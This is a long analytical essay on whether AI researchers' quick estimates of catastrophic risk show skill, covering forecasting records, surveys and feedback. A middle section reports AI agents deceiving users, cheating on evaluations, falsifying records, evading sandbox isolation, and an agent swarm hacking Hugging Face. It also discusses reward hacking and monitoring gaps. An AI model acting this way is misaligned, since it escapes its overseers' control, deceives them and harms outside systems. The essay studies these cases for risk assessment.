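The probability of catastrophe by this route is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄. Suppose that people without relevant skill put the first factor between 0.3 and 0.9 and each of the others between 0.1 and 0.8. These ranges are invented, but few people would call them absurd. The lowest product is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0003, and the highest is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46, which is about 1,500 times as large.

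If the researcher has enough skill at judging the first factor to narrow it to between 0.6 and 0.7, the product runs from 0.06% to about 36%, instead of from 0.03% to 46%. That is still a 600-fold difference. More skill at the first factor couldn't narrow the range much further, because the other three factors alone produce a 512-fold difference (8 × 8 × 8).

These extremes are a little unfair to her, since the factors are unlikely to be all at the bottom of their ranges or all at the top. But dropping the extremes does not help her much. If the factors are independent and their values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of products span a range of a little under 40-fold before her skill is taken into account and a little over 30-fold afterwards.

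A sceptic could fairly object that he doesn't need to know all four factors, because if any one is tiny, so is their product. Someone who thinks the risk is high needs all four to be large, though she could also point to other routes, such as people using AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately, which would add to the total risk. The sceptic therefore has good reason to look for a tiny factor, but he still needs grounds for saying it is tiny. If he picks irreversibility, experience with training runs won't provide those grounds, however much of it he has.

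### The best case for the researchers

Researchers do know things that bear on the later factors. Someone who has trained models for ten years has seen failures that a polished demonstration hides, such as a model that passes a test but fails when someone rewords the questions, or an agent that loses track of its task halfway through. She is well placed to notice when a story about catastrophe depends on an unstated assumption that software will work far better than any she has used. If the story requires an AI system to carry out a secret plan for two years without a blunder, her sense that "these things never work that well" draws on relevant experience.

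She has probably also lived through a lot of hype. Companies promised driverless cars within a few years and missed the date, and many impressive results in papers did not hold up when other people tried the method. She has sensibly learned to discount announcements, but she cannot learn from this experience how large the discount should be for a new kind of system, or how to tell in advance which announcement will turn out to be true.

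Her third advantage is knowing that training adjusts a model towards whatever earns a better score. Nothing in this process resembles the evolutionary history that made humans competitive and afraid of death, so a researcher may be right to wince when people talk about AI "wanting" power the way a person might. But the same knowledge also partly supports the worry. Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, is a familiar problem in the field. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a well-known program from about a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing. People who have spent weeks fixing such faults have practical grounds for believing that a system can learn the wrong goal.

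So a researcher's quick answer may well be better informed than a random person's, at least about what systems can do and partly about what goals they learn. But when her answer rests on such knowledge, she can usually say what the knowledge is, and others can then check whether it still applies to the latest systems and bears on the factor in question. If she can't say what it is, she has no equivalent of the neonatal nurses' blood tests to check her answer against.

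### Feedback that rewards either answer

AI may never become dangerous, or it may be safe until systems are capable enough to escape human control and then be very dangerous. In either case, a researcher who started dismissing the risk in 2010 would have been right every year so far. The environment is wicked as well as unhelpful because more than fifteen years of apparent confirmation can keep increasing her confidence, even though nothing she has observed distinguishes between the two possibilities.

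The years without an AI disaster count against predictions that the systems of 2015 or 2020 would cause a catastrophe. They also count somewhat against the idea that danger rises smoothly with capability, since smaller disasters should then come first, but not against the idea that danger begins only past some threshold.

Precautions make the record even harder to interpret. If a company holds back a system because it behaved badly in tests, nobody finds out what the system would have done, just as the hiring manager never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. Sceptical and alarmed researchers may then disagree about whether the precaution was needless or prevented serious harm.

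People who warn of catastrophe get equally poor feedback if their warning has no date. No number of quiet years can refute "AI will eventually escape our control", because the event could still happen later, and every incident looks like the beginning of it. The doctor who spread typhoid could have discovered his mistake by washing his hands for a month, but someone who issues an undated warning has no similar check.

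Researchers do get quick, clear feedback from their colleagues' reactions. A joke about killer robots gets a laugh in one laboratory and an awkward silence in another. Some researchers may therefore have developed intuitions about which opinion is respectable where they work, and mistake these for intuitions about AI.

Specific, dated predictions would help. A sceptic could name something agents will still be unable to do in two years, and someone alarmed could name a kind of failure that should appear by then. Each would have to say beforehand how a wrong prediction would change their estimate. They would gradually learn about the second and fourth rows of the table, but not the last.

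### Is there a theory to rely on?

Machine learning does not yet have anything comparable to the conservation of energy, which justifies a physicist's instant rejection of a perpetual motion machine. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a theory "is emerging". Its proponents want a mathematical theory that predicts from first principles what experiments will find about how training proceeds, what a network represents internally and how well it performs. Even a mature version would mostly bear on the first two factors in the product above, since it couldn't predict whether a government will react in time.

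Researchers also have narrower findings about unintended behaviour. In 2025, they described emergent misalignment, in which further training on a small range of bad examples, such as unsafe advice in one field, makes a model behave badly in many others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a consistent statistical relationship between how well a model learns such behaviour in the training field and how much of it appears elsewhere. The relationship holds across several families of models, and a skill could eventually be based on this sort of regularity. But the reason for the broad effect is contested, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed with the format of the answers and with who or what graded them.

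Detecting the warning signs also tends to require special tools. In one test in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), a hidden behaviour appeared at a rate of 63.4% after training. Searching the training data for suspicious words or meanings had predicted 0%. A method that uses the model's internal workings had predicted 23.2%, which was far too low but did indicate a problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes a statistical model that uses measurements taken during training to predict later reward hacking. Its score of 0.82 means that, given one case where the hacking later occurs and one where it doesn't, it would rank them correctly about 82% of the time. These results are encouraging for people who take the measurements, but they give little support to the judgment of someone who has only glanced at the system or at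 an argument about it.

Armstrong and Sotala discuss the "no free lunch" theorems, which some people have used to try to dismiss advanced AI. The theorems prove that no method outperforms the average in every possible circumstance. But no human will ever face most of those circumstances, so a machine could beat every human in every situation that humans actually encounter without contradicting the theorems.

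Instrumental convergence can mislead in the same way. It is a strong argument about a system that plans competently towards a lasting goal, but it does not show that training produces such systems, or that one could succeed against people trying to stop it. A person who goes straight from the argument to "we will all die" is applying it to systems that may not meet its assumptions. Both sides can make considered arguments, but neither has a law that settles the question quickly.

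### The incidents of 2026

For a long time, researchers who wondered whether AI systems would pursue unintended goals had to rely mostly on examples like the boat race, but they now have much richer material. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The accompanying catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of these, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive. METR also judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating.

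No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR also thought the agents were far from being able to set up a rogue copy that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. But METR relied mainly on public reports and can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. It also picked the most interesting examples from its own tests, so the 44 cases don't show how often such incidents happen.

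In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, the agents were taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation under reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to isolate them, communicated through unauthorised channels and entered outside systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that more than half of the agents had joined the attack. Some joined after recognising that it was outside their task.

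This improves the fourth row of the table more than any other. Researchers have a detailed record of unintended behaviour in very capable systems, including signs that came before the event. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It believes that training then reinforced the cheating. Someone who regularly watched for such signs, predicted what would follow and checked the result could develop real skill at these predictions.

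But even here the feedback is ambiguous. OpenAI says attempts to look up solutions online were a primary driver of the incident, while METR thinks the attack was mainly an effort to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. These explanations overlap but could suggest different remedies. The evidence was also hard to interpret. About 7% of the records that METR assessed contained small passages that agents had falsified, and there was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI systems they call "often-unreliable". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate how the "motives" behind the worst ones arose from training, which would be unnecessary if the causes were already clear.

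The incident can also support opposite snap judgments. A sceptic can point out that the agents were trying to pass a test, that some refused to join in, and that the tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when the same model runs with the public product's instructions and software. Someone who is alarmed can reply that OpenAI had tested the isolation, that the agents escaped it anyway, and that the company called the incident a "warning shot". These points are all true, but how much evidence they provide about future systems depends on whether safeguards will improve as fast as agents do, which the incident alone can't settle.

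It also adds a case to the fifth row, on whether anyone notices and corrects a problem. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May. An OpenAI team saw some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. They closed the route the agents had been using, and by 8 July the agents had found another. A security alert on 19 July led to the discovery, about ten weeks after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run those monitors on these evaluations. It has since improved its monitoring, and it estimates that the system in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than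 a day before the break-in.

OpenAI did eventually notice, delayed some of its training and tightened its controls. It was slow to detect the problem but made a substantial correction, and people can reasonably disagree about which is the better guide to the future. This is one case from one company, and it reveals very little about how governments would behave. The incident adds less to the other rows. It provides some information about agents' current capabilities, which may help with two-year forecasts, but almost none about when HLMI will arrive. Because people were able to stop this failure, it also doesn't provide an example of one they couldn't stop.

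Better feedback doesn't automatically reach everyone in the field. A researcher who builds systems for reading medical scans may know about the incident only from the news. Reading about it might rightly change her opinion, but it doesn't give her the repeated practice that skilled intuition requires. The answers in the latest AI Impacts survey can't reflect any of this, because the team collected them in December 2024.

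### Safety researchers and professional forecasters

Critics of machine learning researchers' snap judgments sometimes propose listening to AI safety researchers instead. Some safety researchers have an advantage in the fourth row. A person who spends every week testing whether models deceive their users gets far more relevant practice than one who spends it making models faster, and her hunch about how the next model will behave in such a test could be very useful. That skill would not help her predict how governments will respond or whether a failure would be permanent, and she has no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else. Other safety researchers work mainly on long-run arguments and may rarely test a model, so their authority depends on how good those arguments are.

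Safety researchers have also heard the arguments many times, so their conclusions come to mind easily. If a researcher worked through the objections years ago, her quick answer deserves as much weight as that reasoning does, but the ease with which she gives it is not further evidence that it is right.

Professional forecasters have a different advantage. They make many predictions about events in the coming year, find out whether they were right, and learn how often events they give a 10% chance actually happen. This may well help them with the second row, and may protect them from wild overconfidence elsewhere. But their successes in the geopolitical tournaments came mostly from considered judgment, and nobody has scored them on irreversible failures of advanced AI.

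A forecaster who has to answer quickly will probably look for a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. For a catastrophe without precedent, it is hard to decide what counts as similar. She will get a very low number if she compares AI with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and a much higher one if she compares it with what happened to other species once humans became more capable than them. Her training in probability doesn't tell her which comparison to choose, so if she chooses instantly, she is making another snap judgment.

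The test therefore gives no reason to replace one group's unexamined opinions with another's. If a language model engineer's instant estimate of 0% doesn't count as skill because she has never had feedback on catastrophes, neither does a safety researcher's instant 90% or a forecaster's instant 1%.

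## The forecasting record of AI researchers

The theory of expert intuition gives good reason to expect AI researchers to be poor at predicting their field more than a few years ahead. Enough of their old predictions can now be checked to test this. Nearly all of these predictions are about what AI systems will be able to do and when, which is an easier question than the probability of extinction.

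### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala applied Shanteau's list of task features to predicting the year when AI will match human abilities. The only feature that clearly favoured the experts was that people expect such predictions to contain errors. Some features were hard to apply because a prediction about human-level AI might count as a judgment about a thing or about behaviour. The worst problem was the lack of feedback.

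Experts could have made forecasting easier by splitting the problem into parts, testing a model against existing data, or publishing interim predictions. Some did, but Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprisingly large number did not, and some relied entirely on gut feeling.

They also thought that the difficulty of predicting human-level AI depends on what is still missing. If it only needs a lot more ordinary work, experts might predict its date fairly well, much as companies can roughly predict when a video game will be finished. If it needs a new idea, predicting its date is more like predicting when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from the nineteenth century, and mathematicians seldom try to do that. Many predictors assumed that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain speed, often the estimated speed of the brain, without arguing that no new idea was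 needed.

Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 published predictions about AI, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year by which the predictor considered human-level AI 50% likely if there was one, and the median if the prediction combined several experts' opinions. He had to use his judgment for phrases like "within thirty years".

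The resulting dates were often fifty years apart, so most of the predictors must have been badly wrong. The predictions also clustered around twenty years ahead. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, and in 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. A cynical explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but late enough that he will probably have retired before anyone can hold him to the date. Another cynical theory, that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, fit the data poorly. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates were within five years of it.

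Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these had much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past predictions that had failed.

### A misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. One column recorded how the predictor had reached the date, with eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed there was an error, and Sotala suggested that they had misread this column.

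The "expert" label seems to have covered both experts who gave only their own intuition as a reason and non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. An expert who argued from a model was therefore counted as a non-expert. At least five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were labeled experts for some predictions and non-experts for others.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

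| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Each group contains few predictions, but the groups do appear to differ. That doesn't mean any of them was more accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon have an obvious reason to work on it, so the first group may have entered the field because of their early predictions rather than formed those predictions through the work.

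The task analysis, the wide spread of dates and the result about life expectancy still hold after the correction. Across all the predictions, 36% still fall 10 to 25 years ahead. The claim that experts and non-experts gave the same dates no longer holds. Even if true, it would not have shown that they were equally accurate, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged.

They also found, by accident, that predictions backed only by authority looked much like the others. This is weak evidence about snap judgments, because the authority group was not all experts relying on intuition and the other group was not all people who gave reasons. Grace thinks it is hard to draw useful conclusions from comparing the two.

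### Scoring the 2016 survey

Scoring forecasters' probabilities against events is a better way to find out how accurate they are. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a researcher gives an 80% chance that AI will win a certain contest this year and a 30% chance that it will pass a certain exam, and both things happen. Her errors are 0.2 and 0.7, and her Brier score is the average of their squares, 0.04 and 0.49, which is 0.265. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster would score 0. She did slightly worse than someone who answers 50% to every question, who always scores 0.25 because every error is 0.5.

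Besides asking about high-level machine intelligence, the 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing simple Python code. For each task, they estimated how many years it would be until AI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being able to do it. By February 2023 many of those dates had passed, so the forecasts could be scored. On one scoring from that month, the researchers as a group had the overall pace about right. AI had managed 10 of the tasks, while their median answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21 (originally 0.19, before a correction to two of the tasks). Putting every date 1.5 times further away would have worsened the score to 0.26, and putting every date 1.5 times closer would have worsened it to 0.29.

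These figures depend on difficult decisions about what counts as done. The scoring treated writing a good high school essay as something AI could not yet do. If that task counts as done, the researchers' score becomes 0.24 and both shifted versions score 0.29.

The researchers' score of 0.21 is also little or no better than what someone who knew nothing about the tasks would have got by giving all 32 the same probability. Any probability from 20% to 40% would have scored between 0.21 and 0.23. About 70% of the researchers' penalty came from six tasks that AI had managed but for which the scoring assigned the researchers a forecast of only 10%. Four of the six were transcribing speech, writing simple code, and answering two kinds of open-ended question.

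This is a little unfair to the researchers. The scoring usually rounded their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, and a finer method would probably have given them a slightly better result. They also seem to have had some idea of which tasks would come first, because shuffling their forecasts among the tasks at random would worsen their average score to about 0.27. But they succeeded mostly by getting the average pace right, and a group could easily get that single fact right by luck.

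### The same questions six years later

The 2022 edition of the survey suggests that luck played a part. It used the same wording for the same tasks, and only about 6% of its respondents had also taken part in 2016. By Scott Alexander's count in *Through a Glass Darkly*, the 2016 respondents were too early on six tasks and too late on six. The 2022 respondents did far worse. They expected five of the tasks to take between four and ten years, but Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, could do all five.

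AI researchers surveyed in 2022 also gave future dates for things AI had already done. An AI system had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but their median forecast was that AI would be able to win the tournament in 2027. Some respondents may have assumed they were misunderstanding the question because AI could already do what it described, but that can't explain the wrong forecasts for tasks that ChatGPT managed a few months later.

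Alexander reports that nine tasks happened earlier than expected and none later. The lack of late tasks is less informative than it seems, because the earliest median date for any task was 2024, so none could have been late when he was writing. It is more informative that respondents had given eight of the tasks less than a 10% chance of success by then. If such probabilities were right, one would expect at most about three successes among 32 tasks. However, most of the eight arrived with a single product, so they are closer to one large surprise than to eight separate ones.

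Alexander suspects that the second group did so much worse because both groups were choosing intervals that sounded reasonable. They gave about three years for tasks that seemed easy, five to ten for medium ones, and about fifty for very hard ones. Someone who answers "about seven years" for any medium task will be accurate if asked seven years before the event, but far off if asked three months before. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years further into the future. If respondents had been repeating the same intervals, it would have moved six years, and if they had been tracking fixed dates, it would not have moved unless they had learned something new.

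This looks like attribute substitution. The respondents may have judged how hard each task sounded and converted that impression into a number of years. There are other explanations, and different people took the two surveys. Respondents answer many questions in a few minutes, so their answers are probably the closest thing there is to a scored record of AI researchers' snap judgments. The record contains one bad result and one good result that a uniform guess could nearly have matched.

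### Forecasts by people who took their time

Forecasters in tournaments usually have longer to think, so their results show how much of the problem is haste. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest to predict how AI would score on benchmarks, or standard tests, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Progress was much faster than the forecasters expected. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, meaning that their probabilities matched the outcomes more closely. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments on world affairs, kept underestimating progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, describes the experts as further off than the professional forecasters, so it is unclear which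 group did better. If the researchers did improve, that is to be expected of people who get clear feedback within a year or two.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has the larger record. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts from several fields for a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025. On four of the AI questions, the participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

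| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less surprised by AI than the superforecasters were, which is some evidence that knowledge of a subject helps. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the third percentile in the tournament.

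Another comparison was with two rules that require no expertise. One assumes that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Taking a median cancels errors in opposite directions, so it could do little to correct the mistake that both groups made on AI.

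Participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Adding a standard amount of progress to every forecast would therefore not correct them, because each field needs a different correction.

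The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

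A reader's comment on that post makes the result look less dramatic. The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty. This is unlikely but not absurd, particularly since companies keep testing new models and the forecast was for the best score. The experts almost certainly underestimated the models, but one small test can't show by how much.

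### Forecasters who already worry about AI

People who are alarmed about AI might be better at predicting its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored predictions that 421 people had made, about a year in advance, of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of them found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. About three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence, a much larger share than in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

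The forecasters' median predictions were good for benchmarks. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 7 points too high on a software repair test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They did worse on other questions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

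This survey doesn't show that people worried about AI forecast better, because no similarly large group of people who were relaxed about AI took it. It also covered only one year, while the 2022 tournament's AI questions ran for up to three. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected it later.

Some forecasters who are alarmed about AI have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and then rapidly becoming far more capable than people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. A later update put it at about 75%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares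 a wider range of forecasters over 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would do the job better within about five years. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) takes 2021 as the deadline and marks the forecast as missed. Hospitals still employed radiologists in 2021, and they still train new ones.

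Few people knew more than Hinton about networks that recognise images, the part of the forecast closest to his work. But radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. How soon a hospital could do without them depends on regulators, liability for missed tumours, and how well software works with unfamiliar scanners and patients. Hinton had no comparable practice at predicting these things. His forecast looks like a case of fractionated expertise and the overconfidence that comes with it.

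Someone who thinks Hinton exaggerates the danger of extinction could reasonably cite his mistaken forecast about radiologists, because both predictions required him to infer what the world will do with a network from what the network can do. But one famous miss can't establish how accurate he usually is, and a mistake about hospital staffing doesn't make extinction any less likely.

Public predictions by prominent people are also an unrepresentative sample, since the boldest ones attract the most attention. The AI Forecast Ledger has settled five forecasts, and four were wrong, all because they overestimated how soon AI would advance. The one correct forecast was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the tournament's experts had given an 8.6% chance. The field therefore seems to overpromise when judged by famous statements, but looks too cautious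 when judged by survey medians.

### Does underestimating progress mean underestimating risk?

All these records concern events at most a few years away, and nearly all of them concern capabilities. They may still bear on catastrophic risk, because researchers who keep expecting too little progress may also expect too little danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives one reason to think so: companies decide what to release using forecasts that underestimate progress, and governments assume that change will be gradual, so a dangerous system could arrive before anyone is ready for it.

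The argument has some force, and the earlier product of four factors shows where it applies. Suppose a researcher estimates a 50% chance that a sufficiently capable system is built, 40% that it has unintended goals, 50% that no one corrects it in time and 50% that the result is permanent. The product is 5%. If she then learns that progress is much faster than she thought and raises the first number to 80%, the product rises to 8%. If she also decides that people will have less time to react and raises the third number to 70%, it rises to about 11%.

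But faster progress could also help with the other steps. Suppose the same advances produce much better tools for finding faults in AI systems, so she halves the chance of unintended goals to 20% but leaves the third number at 50%. Her total falls to 4%, slightly below where she started. The forecasting record supports a higher risk estimate only if dangerous abilities will outpace the safeguards, and benchmark scores can't show whether they will.

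In the main AI Impacts question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, so an error about when it will arrive doesn't directly make their answer wrong. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast arrival date became much earlier, but estimates of an extremely bad outcome did not rise. Either researchers do not think faster progress makes the outcome worse, or many of them have never considered how the two are connected.

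The 2022 tournament provides a more direct check. If people who misjudge the near future also misjudge the danger in a consistent direction, accurate forecasters should give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than inaccurate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and long-term risk estimates, none of them statistically significant. This is evidence against treating a good short-term record as support for anyone's risk estimate, whether high or low. It is a weak test of the argument about AI progress, though, because the accuracy scores also covered hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and many other topics, so a person could do well overall while being badly wrong about AI.

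One scored question in Epoch AI's survey was more directly about danger. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that AI would give meaningful help to people without expertise. So even a group that was unusually worried about AI underestimated one dangerous capability. But the rating concerns what a model could help someone do, and a catastrophe would also require someone to try, succeed and get past every safeguard.

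Brier scores alone cannot show whether researchers judge catastrophic risk well. If no catastrophe happens by some deadline, a forecast of 0% scores 0, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.09. The lowest forecast gets the best score even if the danger was real and people were lucky. Distinguishing a true risk of 1% from one of 5% would take hundreds of comparable cases, and we can observe only one.

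The reply that progress and risk are separate questions is therefore correct, but a judgment about risk can still depend on a forecast of progress. A researcher who dismisses the risk because advanced AI is a long way off is making a kind of forecast that has mostly been too slow in recent years. Someone who expects catastrophe because AI will take over AI research by a particular month could also be wrong about the timing, since events have moved more slowly than *AI 2027* projected. When a researcher answers in seconds and gives no reason, nobody can tell whether her estimate depends on such a forecast.

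## Surveys, interviews and personal accounts of prior thought

A survey team can't observe how a researcher forms an estimate, but it can ask how much she had thought about the subject beforehand. AI Impacts asked two such questions in its 2023 survey. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

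The other respondents shouldn't all be counted as unengaged, because "a great deal" was the highest answer available. Grace and colleagues also give counts for groups of lower answers to the question about social impacts. Everyone received that question, so the shares below assume about 2,700 replies, roughly the number who answered the question on HLMI's long-run impact.

| Thought given to social impacts of smarter-than-human machines | Respondents | Approximate share |
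|---|---|---|
| Very little or a little | 621 | 23% |
| Something in between | about 970 | 36% |
| A lot or a great deal | 1,113 | 41% |

About a quarter of respondents said they had thought little about the "social impacts" of AI, and considerably more said they had thought a lot about them. Nobody checked these answers, and the term covers much besides catastrophe. A researcher who has worried for years about AI and wages can truthfully answer "a lot" without having considered why a system might resist being switched off. A quarter is therefore closer to a minimum for the share who have thought little about catastrophic risk.

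There is a little evidence about how carefully people answered. On the questions about when AI would reach various milestones, 206 of 2,752 respondents gave at least one impossible set of probabilities that fell over time, such as a higher chance of AI managing a task within ten years than within twenty. Only about 3% of the answers had this error. Most respondents seem to have taken basic care, but they may still never have thought about the subject before.

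### Does more thought go with more concern?

When asked directly about extinction, people who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%, and people who had thought little gave 5%. The two groups may differ less than this suggests, because answers cluster at round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to nearly 10%. This probably happened between the third and fourth editions.

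Grace and colleagues also published a much larger difference between the two groups, on the long-run impact of HLMI, but it is probably a misprint. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. But in the next table, the median for an extremely bad outcome is 5% among those who had thought more, so at least half of them answered 5% or less, and 71% can't have answered more than 10%. The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict in the opposite direction. Only 41% of the same group are listed as giving more than 10%, yet the group's median is 15%.

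Both contradictions disappear if the 71 and the 41 were accidentally swapped. The share giving a substantial chance to an extremely bad outcome would then be 41% among those who had thought a lot and 34% among those who had thought little. Combining the two groups gives about 38%, which matches the share of the whole sample that gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. The printed figures would give 58%. The swap is an inference from the published tables, but the anonymised data are public, so anyone who wants to rely on the 71% could check it.

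If the swap is right, the people who had thought more about the subject were also slightly more likely to give a substantial chance to an extremely good outcome (71% against 68%). More thought would then be associated with slightly more weight on both extremes rather than with general pessimism.

Researchers with long experience in AI are slightly less concerned. In the whole sample, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 51.4% of those who had spent ten years or more in their current field and 48% of those who had spent twenty. The data are consistent with veterans having learned to ignore hype, but also with their having formed their opinions when AI barely worked.

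Portfolio's account of the fourth edition doesn't break the answers down by prior thought, but it indirectly suggests that some respondents had not connected their opinions with one another. About half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. But when asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, only 46% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for a powerful AI with wrongly set goals and 43% for an AI that causes a catastrophe, compared with 83% for false information such as deepfakes. Someone who had thought hard about a 10% chance of extinction would probably find it at least substantially concerning. This evidence is weak, however, because that person might expect the catastrophe to happen more than thirty years from now or by some other route.

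Researchers' policy preferences are no better as a sign of engagement, because people can prefer slower or faster progress without having considered what a slowdown would involve. In the fourth edition, 34% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and the same share preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems, though the two surveys differ in their samples and questions.

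### What researchers make of other people's worries

In 2023 the AI Impacts team asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", a combined 55% that sceptics can cite. The combined figure was 59% a year earlier. Only about 17% of the 2023 respondents answered "not much" or "hardly at all".

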